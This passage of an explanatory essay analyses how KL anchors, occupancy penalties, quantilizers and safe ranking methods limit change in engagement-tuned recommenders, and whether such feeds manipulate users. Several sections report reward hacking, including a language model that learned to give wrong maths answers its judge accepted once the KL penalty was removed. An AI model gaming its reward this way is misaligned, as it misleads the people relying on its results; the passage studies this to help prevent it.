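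None of those rounds would look alarming, because each has a divergence of about 0.001 nats or less. All twenty add up to 0.018 nats, while the final policy's divergence from the first is 0.38 nats. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so splitting a move into twenty equal steps makes their total divergence roughly twenty times smaller than that of the single move. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) analyzes a policy with two options under a fixed KL limit per step. In each round, the policy moves a fixed distance from its latest position toward the option with the higher estimated reward, so the limit never stops it from moving far from where it started.

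A fixed reference prevents this accumulation. In the online training that Kang analyzes, the team refits the reward each round but still anchors every new policy to the original reference. If all twenty rounds in the example had used π_0 as the reference, with the same engagement reward and β, the compulsive share would have stopped at 21.5%.

Accumulation can also work in the user's favor. Suppose the new reward favors valued items by ln 2 in every round, and the team resets the reference to the latest policy after each round. The compulsive share falls from 60% to 42.9%, then to 27.3% and 15.8%. Anchoring to the previous policy only delays the shift away from compulsive items when the reward consistently favors valued ones. If the reward still includes engagement, the compulsive share keeps rising.

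These results assume that each round reaches its exact optimum. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derived the β/k result in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and compared it with real training. They trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. One run used β = 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps, and another used β = 0.06 with a fixed reference. After 1,200 steps, when the two should match, their proxy rewards were similar, but the run with resets had a much higher true reward.

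Lowering β alone did not reproduce that gain. At the best settings, the model's summaries scored higher than the reference summaries on the stand-in for the true reward 78% of the time with resets and 62% without. One of the four models tested, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, showed no such advantage, at about 82% either way. Ackermann and colleagues think that long rounds between resets let the policy settle where small changes barely affect the reward and where the reward model is more accurate. So the formula seems to predict roughly how much the proxy reward will rise, but it predicts the true reward poorly.

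Many teams start training from a copy of the reference, so a run that stops early should usually retain more of the old policy than the formula implies. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a language model's base version typically serves as both the starting point and the KL reference, and that its biases can persist through training. If a team that starts from such a copy removes the KL penalty, training still starts from the old policy.

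If the reward changes from round to round, the exponents still add. The final policy is π_0 multiplied by exp(Σ r_i/β_i), so a new reward has to outweigh the sum of the earlier terms. The calculation fails if the recommendations change the scores. For example, if people who see more compulsive videos come to want more of them, e depends on the policy and no single tilt describes the result.

### The limit on change applies in both directions

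The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of items. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most √(KL/2). For any set H of harmful items, then,

|π(H) − π_ref(H)| ≤ √( KL(π‖π_ref)/2 )

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) gives the general version, in which the average of any bounded quantity, such as a user's regret about a video rated from 0 to 1, changes by at most its range times the same square root. *TMS* (2026) uses the inequality to bound how far a language model's performance can drift from its base model's, and shows that the bound also holds when the divergence is averaged over prompts. A recommendation team could likewise average the divergence over users and situations.

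In the example, the compulsive share fell from 60% to 42.9%, with a divergence of 0.06 nats. Pinsker's inequality limits the change at that divergence to 17.3 percentage points, and the actual change was 17.1. With a different reward, the compulsive share could have risen to 76% at the same divergence.

A tight anchor therefore limits improvement as much as deterioration. If a team holds each release to 0.001 nats from the current system, no category of harm can grow or shrink by more than 2.2 percentage points in one release. If compulsive items start at 60%, they will still make up at least 57.8% in the next release. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves a similar limit for reward. If extreme rewards are about as rare under the reference as in a bell curve, the possible gain grows only with the square root of the KL divergence, whatever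 algorithm is used.

Pinsker's inequality gives much too loose a bound for rare outcomes. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends solving the two-outcome KL formula numerically when a tighter answer matters. For a harm that makes up 1% of the reference's recommendations, a KL divergence of 0.06 nats permits a rise to about 6%, where Pinsker would allow 18%. Removing that harm entirely requires a divergence of only −log 0.99, or 0.01 nats, while removing the compulsive 60% of the feed would require 0.92 nats. An anchor therefore does little to stop the team from eliminating a rare harm that it can identify, but makes it hard to change most of what the feed shows.

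### When the reward overrides the anchor

The new reward outweighs the old tilt between two groups when

(difference in r)/β > (difference in e)/α

For the reward to outweigh the sixfold tilt in the example, β must be smaller than the difference in reward divided by 1.79. Some generative recommenders use a β of 0.001, at which a reward difference of 0.0018 would cancel the tilt if training reached the exact optimum. In Chidambaram and colleagues' tests of weighted imitation, the best temperatures were 0.5 to 1.0. Canceling the same tilt at those temperatures would take a difference of 0.9 to 1.8 stars on a five-star scale, if the rewards are raw stars. Premise 1 therefore largely fails for an explicit penalty with a β of 0.001 but holds for weighted imitation.

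Reducing β can correct only those faults of the old recommender that the reward measures. If users give the same survey answers about compulsive and valued videos, for example, the compulsive share stays at 60% for every β.

No reward can make the trained policy show a video that π_b never shows. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that DPO's implied reward is undefined where the reference probability is zero and unreliable where it is small. If the old system showed one video a thousandth as often as another, the first video's r/β must be 6.9 higher for the trained policy to show both equally often.

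He et al. saw something like this in an image generator that almost never drew ten objects correctly when asked. They trained it on prompts for one to nine objects, then tested it on ten. It succeeded 9% of the time when trained with a penalty weight of β = 0.04 and 28% when trained with no penalty.

Lowering β also magnifies every error in the reward. We can see this by adding a third group to the example, videos that the reward model overrates, perhaps because their creators plead with viewers for good survey answers. These videos make up 1% of the old recommender's output. The reward model scores them above compulsive items by three times the margin it gives valued items, although they benefit users no more than compulsive items do. The first row below shows the old recommender.

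| Reference | r/β in favor of valued items | Compulsive | Valued | Overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_b | 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| π_b | ln 2 | 41% | 53% | 5% |
| π_b | ln 6 | 12% | 46% | 42% |
| π_0 | ln 2 | 10% | 81% | 8% |

Strengthening the reward from ln 2 to ln 6 removes most of the compulsive items but replaces them with overrated ones, and the share of valued items falls. Anchoring to π_0 with the reward at ln 2 removes slightly more compulsive items and lets in far fewer overrated ones. Changing the reference can therefore achieve something that changing β cannot, although the example assumes that π_0 is known.

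Experiments with other kinds of models give some idea of what happens when the anchor is removed. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics, using a similarly small model to judge its answers. Accuracy started at 37.5%. It rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and fell to 1.9% without one, as the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. When a program checked the answers instead, the penalty made almost no difference: accuracy was 72.4% with it and 72.9% without. A recommender's reward is more like the fallible judge than the program, so a team that drops the anchor should expect some of the decline seen with the judge.

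He et al. found a milder version of the same trade-off when they trained an image generator to follow complicated prompts. With no penalty, its score on that task rose from 0.63 to 0.94, but a measure of human preference that training did not use fell from 9.7 to 6.9. With a penalty of β = 0.01, the preference score was 10.2, but the task score reached only 0.81.

Their own method applies the penalty to only about 10% of images, those whose scores from the reward model are suspiciously high compared with those from two other reward models. It also resets the reference periodically and rewards variety. It reached a task score of 0.95 and kept the preference score at 9.3. A recommender could use the same selective penalty, which would confine the hidden engagement reward to items with doubtful scores. The team would need other reward models that do not share the first one's mistakes.

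Gradient regularization offers protection without a reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues penalize the size of the training gradient, which steers the policy toward regions where the reward changes little when the policy does. This raised accuracy with the fallible judge to 67.8%, higher than with the KL penalty. They warn that it could also favor a broad region where the reward is consistently wrong. A survey model that overrates compulsive videos across the catalogue could create such a region.

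## What closeness to the current recommender guarantees

An anchor to the deployed recommender preserves part of the old engagement objective, but a careful team may still prefer it to the alternatives. People have used the current system for months or years, and the company has seen their complaints and survey answers and knows how many left. Some effects of a feed, such as habits that take months to form, appear only after long use. An untested policy has no such history of its own, but the closer it stays to the current one, the more of the current one's history applies to it.

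Evidence from the logs also gets thinner as a policy moves away. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, show this for systems that rank a list of results and learn from clicks. Few people look at low positions, so the standard correction divides each click by ρ_0, the probability that the user examined the item under the logging policy. If users would examine the item with probability ρ under a new policy, the variance of one record's contribution to the estimated number of clicks is

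(ρ²/ρ_0²) · Var(click)

Suppose 20% of the people who look at an item click on it, and the new ranking would get half of all users to look. If half of all users also looked under the old ranking, the variance is 0.09. If only 0.5% of users did, the variance is about 10, and the team needs roughly 110 times as many records for an equally precise estimate.

In simulations in *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024), rankers trained by the best standard method on fewer than about 100,000 queries did much worse than the production ranker that had collected the clicks. Two methods that kept the new ranker close to the production ranker matched the latter's performance after about 500 queries. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a 2023 method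 needed 89% to 97% fewer interactions than standard reweighting to match the production ranker.

*Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) finds that conservative methods for learning from a fixed log can cause a Matthew effect, in which popular items crowd out the rest, and that this lowers user satisfaction. A likely reason is that a system that avoids uncertain items will also avoid items the previous system rarely showed.

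### What "safe" means for a ranking

The 2023 method maximizes a pessimistic estimate of performance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true clicks ≥ estimated clicks − √( (Z/N) · ((1−δ)/δ) · d_2 )

N is the number of records, Z depends on the length of the list, and d_2 measures how differently the two policies spread users' attention over the items. With few records, the subtracted term is large and the best choice is to stay near the logging policy. As N grows, the term shrinks toward zero.

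A policy is safe in this sense if it earns at least as many expected clicks as the logging policy. Gupta and colleagues describe this as protecting the user experience, and for a search engine that may be a fair approximation. In a feed, clicks can rise while the user experience gets worse. If people click on 30% of compulsive videos and 20% of valued ones, a new policy that raises the compulsive share from 60% to 80% also raises the click rate from 26% to 28%, so it would count as safe.

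More data does not help with this problem, because the subtracted penalty accounts only for random noise in the clicks. The 2024 experiments include an extreme case in which simulated users tend to click on irrelevant documents and skip relevant ones. As the number of clicks grew, the penalty shrank and performance fell drastically, even at the most cautious setting.

Gupta and colleagues therefore propose a second method, proximal ranking policy optimization (PRPO), which does not depend on a model of how users click. It clips the ratio between a document's weight in the new ranking and its weight in the production ranking. GRPO clips probability ratios in a similar way, but PRPO's reference stays fixed. Under the same misleading clicks, the largest losses were about 10%, 12% and 20% on the three datasets. The paper's theorem bounds the difference from production in both directions, so a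 limit that rules out large losses also rules out large gains.

PRPO worked in these experiments because its reference, the production ranker, was good. That ranker had learned from human relevance judgments for 3% of the training queries, and the experimenters assumed it was safe because such a ranker would serve live traffic. Misleading clicks arrived only afterwards. A recommender tuned for engagement has already learned from the clicks that might be misleading, so keeping a new recommender close to it would limit further damage but not repair existing damage.

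The bound with the fading penalty also does not explain why the method did well in practice. The main 2024 experiment set δ to 0.95, and at that value the theorem guarantees only a 5% chance that the bound holds.

### Reward hacking relative to a base policy

Both ranking methods protect a measured quantity, whereas Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, try to protect the true reward, which nobody observes. They argue that designers usually picture some typical behavior and choose a measure that tracks their goal under it. For example, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally.

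The formal definitions use a base policy, which is also the reference for the penalty. A reward R̃ is a proxy for the true reward R if the two have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on R̃ earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for instance, training on average speed taught an automated car to stop on a highway on-ramp. Traffic on the highway sped up, but the cars behind the automated car waited indefinitely.

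Write J(π,R) for the average reward R under policy π, and σ_R and σ for the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. For any policy that never brings about a combination of situation and action that the base policy never does, the theorem gives

(J(π,R) − J(π_ref,R)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ (J(π,R̃) − J(π_ref,R̃)) / σ − √( (1−r²) · χ² ) ]

The χ² divergence compares the policies' occupancy measures μ, which are how often each policy produces each combination of situation and action over time. It is the sum of (μ_π − μ_ref)²/μ_ref over all combinations. A policy that never did half of what the reference policy does and did the rest twice as often would have a χ² of 1.

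The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward then has variance 1 − r². Moving to a new policy can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so this part can contribute at most √((1−r²)·χ²) to the gain in proxy reward. The rest of the gain is r times the gain in true reward, and dividing by r gives the bound.

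Maximizing the right-hand side is the same as maximizing

J(π,R̃) − λ·√χ², where λ = σ·√(1−r²)

λ is 0.6σ at r = 0.8 and 0.95σ at r = 0.3, so a proxy that tracks the true reward poorly needs a stronger anchor.

If the deployed recommender is the base policy, a new recommender that does the same amount of harm does not count as reward hacking. If 60% of the current feed is compulsive videos, a new feed with 60% meets the standard, and one with 59% counts as an improvement if nothing else changes. Laidlaw and colleagues designed this convention to detect failures of training, and it is reasonable for that purpose. They also prove that if the base policy is nearly optimal and the bound is not negative, the trained policy is nearly optimal too. No similar result guarantees a good trained policy when the base policy is poor.

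The bound can be positive only if the proxy reward has room to rise, so the theorem cannot guarantee any improvement if the base policy already earns the highest possible proxy reward. A company that retrains on the same engagement measure it has optimized for years is close to that maximum.

Differences between users can also keep the bound from being positive. Some people give high survey scores to almost everything, whichever videos they are shown. In a feed with one slot, the bound can be positive only if the choice of video accounts for more than 1 − r² of the proxy's variance, which is 36% at r = 0.8 and 91% at r = 0.3. The paper does not state this condition, but it follows from the theorem. A team could avoid the problem by measuring each score relative to that user's average. This does not change which video is best for the user, but r would then have to be the correlation between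 these relative scores.

### How engagement tuning could weaken the correlation

The correlation depends on what the base policy shows users, so past optimization for engagement could change it. The following is an inference from the definition, not a published result.

Suppose a team uses engagement as a proxy for true benefit, and the two follow a joint bell curve across a catalogue, with a correlation of 0.8. The deployed recommender picks at random among videos above some engagement score. The videos it shows have similar engagement scores, but their benefit still varies a good deal, so the correlation among them is below 0.8. For the same reason, test scores predict college grades less well among admitted students than among all applicants.

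| Videos shown | r | λ | Largest gain the theorem can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole catalogue | 0.80 | 0.60σ | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.48 | 0.88σ | 0.26 |
| Top 1% | 0.38 | 0.92σ | 0.20 |
| Top one in 6,000 | 0.30 | 0.95σ | 0.15 |

The last column is in standard deviations of the true reward per unit of √χ². It is a better guide than λ because σ also shrinks as the recommender becomes more selective. Even a cutoff of one in 6,000 leaves more than 150 videos in a catalogue of a million.

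This argument can fail in several ways. Under the gentler engagement tilt exp(e/α), a bell curve shifts toward higher engagement but keeps its shape, so the correlation stays at 0.8. Selection on engagement may also have little effect on r when the proxy has little to do with engagement, as with a good survey, and it can even raise r. For example, a survey might give valued videos 1 and compulsive videos 0 on average, with random noise of standard deviation 0.3, while the true reward is exactly 1 or 0. If compulsive videos make up 20% of the feed, r is 0.80. If engagement tuning raises their share to 60%, r rises to 0.85 because the feed is more evenly split between the two kinds of video.

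The correlation could also be negative. If the most engaging videos in the deployed feed are mostly the least beneficial, engagement does not meet the definition of a proxy, and the theorem does not apply to training on it.

A team therefore has to estimate r for its own feed. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that r is at least 1 − ε if a learned reward's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, both under the base policy. The team would still need some trusted measure of benefit for a sample of what the recommender shows. If the team overestimates r, it will set λ too low and the guarantee will not hold.

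### Small changes to a feed and large changes in its users

The KL penalty common in language-model training compares action distributions, the probabilities that two policies give to each action in the same situation. The theorem uses occupancy measures, which also include the situations that the actions lead to. The two kinds of KL divergence are equal for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but they differ when actions affect what happens next.

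Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy decided how much insulin to give. The true reward measured the patient's health risk, and the proxy put weight on the cost of insulin. The base policy imitated a controller that the simulator's designers had tuned.

| Training | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |
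| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −74.8 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on state-action occupancy | −48.9 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on state-action occupancy | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

Without an anchor, the policy was about eight times worse than the base policy. The action penalties prevented this but brought no improvement. With the occupancy penalties, the policy recovered most of the gain that training on the true reward would have given. Giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in actions, but it can move a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, and only an occupancy penalty measures that shift.

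The χ² penalty on occupancy had a smaller advantage elsewhere. In the traffic simulator, it improved the true reward from −2.28 to −1.15 thousand, while the KL penalty on actions improved it to −1.33 thousand. These results all use the penalty strength that gave each method the best true reward, which a real team could not observe. Penalty strength matters a lot. When the weight of the KL penalty on actions fell from 0.00025 to 0.0001 in the traffic simulator, the true reward dropped to −45.7 thousand.

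The paper also proves that a penalty on actions, using any of a broad family of divergences, cannot guarantee an improvement in general. In the counterexample, the agent can enter a certain situation but not leave it. The new policy is slightly more likely to enter it than the base policy, and in the long run spends much more of its time there.

The same thing could happen to the users of a feed. Suppose that in each session, the current recommender has a 1% chance of showing a video that draws the user into a lasting habit of late-night viewing, and a new recommender doubles that chance to 2%. Their recommendations diverge by only 0.004 nats per session, but after 50 sessions, 64% of users have the habit, compared with 39% under the old system. A team that looked only at the average divergence per session would see almost no difference between the two recommenders. Adding up the divergence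 over the 50 sessions, and counting each user's sessions only until the habit forms, gives about 0.12 nats. At that total, Pinsker's inequality allows the share of users with the habit to change by up to 25 percentage points.

An occupancy penalty would detect this change directly, since it compares how many users end up in each state. But if 39% of users have the habit under the current recommender, the penalty would also discourage a policy that would reduce that share to 10%. Measuring closeness by users' states gives better protection against new harm but can make existing harm harder to remove.

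The base policies in the experiments also had different origins from a current recommender. Some imitated a tuned insulin controller, a standard model of human driving, and pandemic policies that included those of real governments. For a small tomato-watering puzzle, the researchers trained the base policy on the true reward and added some random actions. The language-model test used an ordinary fine-tuned model. None of these policies came from years of optimizing the proxy. The experiments are good evidence that anchoring to a decent policy prevents reward hacking, but they do not test anchoring to a policy that may already have been exploiting a similar proxy.

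### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

The guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* can be loose, because it does not ask which true reward would be worst for a given policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train for the worst of them. With R̃ rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, and E[R̃] as its average under the new policy, their objective is to maximize

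r · E[R̃] − √(1−r²) · √( χ² − E[R̃]² )

This is also a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, in units of σ_R, and it can be much tighter than the earlier bound. For example, if r is 0.3 and a policy raises each video's probability in proportion to its rescaled proxy score, the earlier theorem guarantees a gain of 0.15 per unit of √χ², and the new one guarantees 0.30, which is the exact gain.

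In the glucose simulator, the new method earned about the same true reward as occupancy regularization, but its worst case was much better (−1.71 compared with −27.54). Part of the difference came from estimating occupancies more carefully. Both methods train a classifier to distinguish the two policies' behavior, and when Liu and colleagues trained the older method's classifier longer, that method's worst case improved to −8.79.

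The reference policy scores zero on this scale because rewards are measured relative to its average reward. So even the robust policy could do worse than the reference if the true reward were the least favorable one, and by this standard the safest choice would have been to keep the reference policy.

The researchers get a more useful answer by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. A policy trained under this assumption had a worst case of 0.20 in the traffic simulator and 0.65 in a pandemic simulator. When they allowed the true reward to include features that training had left out, those figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17. For a recommender, the features might be watch time, likes and survey answers. A certificate of improvement based on those features would not cover lost sleep.

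The method avoids situations that the reference policy never visits, because no correlation constrains the true reward there and the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. This is sensible if there are good reasons for the current recommender not to visit them. But if the recommender has simply never shown a feed that helps people stop watching at midnight, the method excludes a possible remedy. Liu and colleagues list taking the reference policy, the proxy and r as given as a limitation of their method.

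### Trusting the base distribution

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a different way to limit optimization, which depends on a similar assumption. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, described it in an announcement titled *New paper*. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%, so no action can be more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution.

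The bound is useful when harmful actions are rare in the base distribution. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a 0.1-quantilizer takes a harmful action at most 1% of the time. If 60% of recommendations are compulsive, the bound is 600%, which rules nothing out. The quantilizer might still work well if its utility function reliably ranks valued videos above compulsive ones, because the top 10% would then contain no compulsive videos. But that protection would come from the utility function, and quantilizers are used because the utility function may be wrong.

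MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A recommender makes many choices in a row, and the factor of ten applies to each, so a particular sequence of three recommendations could become up to a thousand times as likely as before. This matters if a harm builds up over several videos.

### New harm and existing harm

The table below applies three such limits to a harm that affects 60% of the current feed and one that affects 0.1%. The KL limit equals the divergence in the earlier example, where the compulsive share fell from 60% to 42.9%. The χ² limit permits the same fall.

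| Limit on the new policy | Harm now at 60% could become | Harm now at 0.1% could become |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 0.06 nats | 43% to 76% | 0% to 2.6% |
| √χ² of 0.35 | 43% to 77% | 0% to 1.2% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0% to 100% | 0% to 1% |

All three limits keep the rare harm rare. This is useful because nobody can list in advance every strange thing a new policy might learn to do, and an anchor restricts unforeseen behaviors along with the rest. For the common harm, the KL and χ² limits also block most of the possible improvement, and the quantilizer's limit rules out nothing.

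If a team tolerates a 1% loss per release to allow for noisy measurements, 20 releases could leave the service 18% worse. Small policy changes add up in the same way when the reference moves. Comparing each release with a fixed earlier version prevents the losses from adding up.

Even a fixed comparison only guards against the feed getting worse. That may be enough if the current feed does little harm. But if 60% of the feed is compulsive, every release can pass the test and leave that share unchanged, so a team that wants to reduce it has to set a separate target.

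## Whether current recommenders manipulate their users

Anchoring to the current recommender does little harm if people are mostly glad to have seen what it shows them. According to premises 3 and 4, they often are not, because optimizing for engagement has given the recommender manipulative tendencies.

Premise 3 has good support. Engineers at YouTube and Kuaishou describe training recommenders on signals such as clicks and watch time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) notes that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. It also cites a 2021 report that TikTok's algorithm predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

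Premise 4 is harder to test, because "manipulative tendencies" can refer to three different claims:

- Exploitation: the recommender favors items that exploit lapses of self-control, such as a video that someone watches at midnight and regrets the next morning.
- Preference shift: the recommender changes what users want.
- Rewarded shift: the recommender changes what users want because the change raises the score it trains on.

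A feed can exploit a user's weakness for gossip without making it stronger. It can also change a user's taste by accident, for instance by introducing them to jazz.

### What makes influence manipulative

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four concepts in earlier definitions of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if its behavior is best understood as planning how to affect some objective. Its influence is more covert the less people are aware of how it is trying to change them. The paper cites a definition of harm under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it.

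Each concept is hard to use in a definition. A system may have an incentive to manipulate users but never do so. If the definition doesn't require intent, a harmful recommendation that a system made at random while exploring could count as manipulation. Harm has to be measured against a baseline. Comparing people with their earlier selves would count learning the news as harm, so some researchers try to estimate how people would have changed without the recommender.

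Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because they class influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if not. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy but warns against tying manipulation to it too closely. Feeds illustrate the problem, since many people know that an app keeps them up too late and keep scrolling anyway, and "coercion" is an odd word for that.

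Premise 4 defines manipulation as influence that users would not endorse. This definition is closest to one based on harm, with the user as the judge, and it requires neither incentive nor intent. This suits an argument about anchors, because a KL penalty keeps the new policy close to the reference's probabilities, whatever process produced them. Incentives still matter in the new training, because a reward that also favors manipulation will recreate it even without an anchor.

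### Exploitation without planning

Suppose a service trains a model to predict clicks and always shows the video with the highest prediction. Each training record contains a video's features, the context and whether the user clicked. If people click more often on videos with outraged titles, training gives outrage a positive weight. The model does not predict what the user will want tomorrow, and its training score does not depend on what the user does tomorrow.

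Such a model can still exploit lapses. Suppose that in the evening a user clicks on 30% of the celebrity feuds she sees and 20% of the cooking lessons. If asked the next morning, she would endorse 20% of her clicks on feuds and 90% of those on lessons.

| Per 100 recommendations | Clicks | Clicks she would endorse |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity feuds | 30 | 6 |
| Cooking lessons | 20 | 18 |

The service records only the clicks, so it shows her feuds.

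Carroll and colleagues describe this kind of incentive as lasting one timestep, since making someone angry can bring an immediate click. They think it may partly explain the spread of clickbait and angry posts, although they also point to network effects and supply and demand. Companies have had to explicitly demote both kinds of content, which the researchers treat as some evidence that real systems had learned to favor it.

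### How engagement and value can diverge

Engagement can be a poor guide to value even when users have perfect self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows this with a model in which a service offers two items at each visit and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have the same base value, V_P, for everyone. Niche items have a base value of (1−p)/p for a small fraction p of users and −1 for the rest, which averages to zero across users. The value of each option, including picking neither, also has a random component, and the user always picks the option with the highest total value.

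If the two items have base values V_1 and V_2, then

P(user picks an item) = (e^V_1 + e^V_2) / (1 + e^V_1 + e^V_2)

expected value to the user = log(1 + e^V_1 + e^V_2)

With V_P = 1, showing two popular items gives an 84% chance of engagement and an expected value of 1.86. Replacing one of them with a niche item lowers these to 76% and 1.41 for a user who dislikes niche items. When p is tiny, nearly all users dislike niche items, so the replacement lowers total engagement by 10.6%.

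Average value nevertheless rises by 29.3%, to 2.41. The few users who love niche items gain about 1/p each, which adds about 1 to the average no matter how small p is. Their delight counts as one click per visit in the engagement figures, the same as anyone else's mild interest.

Besbes and colleagues prove that if p is small enough, the policy that maximizes engagement never shows a niche item. Their alternative shows one item of each type until the estimated chance that the user likes niche items falls below p. A user who dislikes niche items picks one only 9% of the time, so the experiment usually ends after one visit for such a user. The next table compares this policy with always showing popular items. The discount factor is the weight the service gives each visit relative to the previous one.

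| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient service loses almost no engagement from the change. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the assumption that a few users value niche items enormously. At p = 0.01, niche items are worth 99 to the users who like them, and popular items are worth 1. Besbes and colleagues also simulate smoother distributions of value, in which engagement and value conflict when few users like niche items.

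No user in this model regrets a choice, so the engagement-maximizing feed is not manipulative, but it doesn't reveal what some users would love. An anchor would also preserve that failure, because if the reference policy never shows niche items, the anchored policy won't show them either, whatever the reward.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a different conflict, over limited attention. Total value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The designers start from a chronological or random feed with high diversity and well-being, and optimize only ad revenue and engagement quality. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

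Suppose, for illustration, that diversity and well-being start at about 7.1 each and the other two quantities start at zero, for a total of about 14.1. If training trades one pair evenly against the other, the total peaks at 20, when all four quantities equal 5, then falls back to about 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero. In this model, optimizing for engagement helps users at first and harms them only after the peak, so premise 3 could be true of a service while premise 4 is false.

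### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a feed of the latest tweets from accounts each person followed. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each user's personalized feed, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

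The table gives the main differences between the feeds, in standard deviations of the ratings in the chronological feed.

| Rating | Engagement-based feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in the tweet, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
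| Reader's feelings about their own in-group | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The difference in anger is large. If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a political tweet from the engagement-based feed would be angrier than one from the chronological feed about 70% of the time. The difference in readers' preferences is much smaller, since on the same assumption they would prefer the chronological feed's political tweet about 55% of the time. For tweets in general, they slightly preferred those from the engagement-based feed.

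Internal experiments at Twitter had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the service. Together with the ratings, this looks like exploitation, since people spent more time with a feed whose political content they liked less. But the extra time may have come from the nonpolitical tweets, or the algorithm may have been bad at predicting which political tweets people value. Researchers could test self-control directly by letting people limit their own future use and checking whether they do.

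Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based feed. Hostility fell mostly because the feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level, so readers apparently endorse many of them. Showing those tweets may be bad for society, but it does not count as manipulating the reader under premise 4.

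According to Milli and colleagues, earlier work by Agan and others found a different pattern on Facebook. Ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preferences showed them less. People may therefore favor their own group by reflex in some settings and by considered preference in others.

In the invented feed, engagement tuning raised the compulsive share from 20% to 60%, an increase of one standard deviation for a yes-or-no outcome that starts at 20%. As a rough comparison, the Twitter audit's figure for hostility, 0.24 standard deviations, would raise the share from 20% to about 30%. That would multiply the odds by 1.7, compared with 6 in the invented feed. A new reward that favors valued items by ln 2 would more than undo the smaller increase, even with the anchor in place.

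The comparison could understate the problem. Hostile tweets are only one kind of content that people might regret, and short videos may tempt people more than text does. The algorithm had also already influenced which accounts people followed and what authors chose to write, so the chronological feed was not free of its effects. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, so the results may not hold for everyone.

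### TikTok, Meta and YouTube

In preliminary findings on November 6, 2026, the European Commission accused TikTok of breaching the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply. The Commission can impose a fine of up to 6% of TikTok's annual global revenue only if it confirms the breach. The company called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

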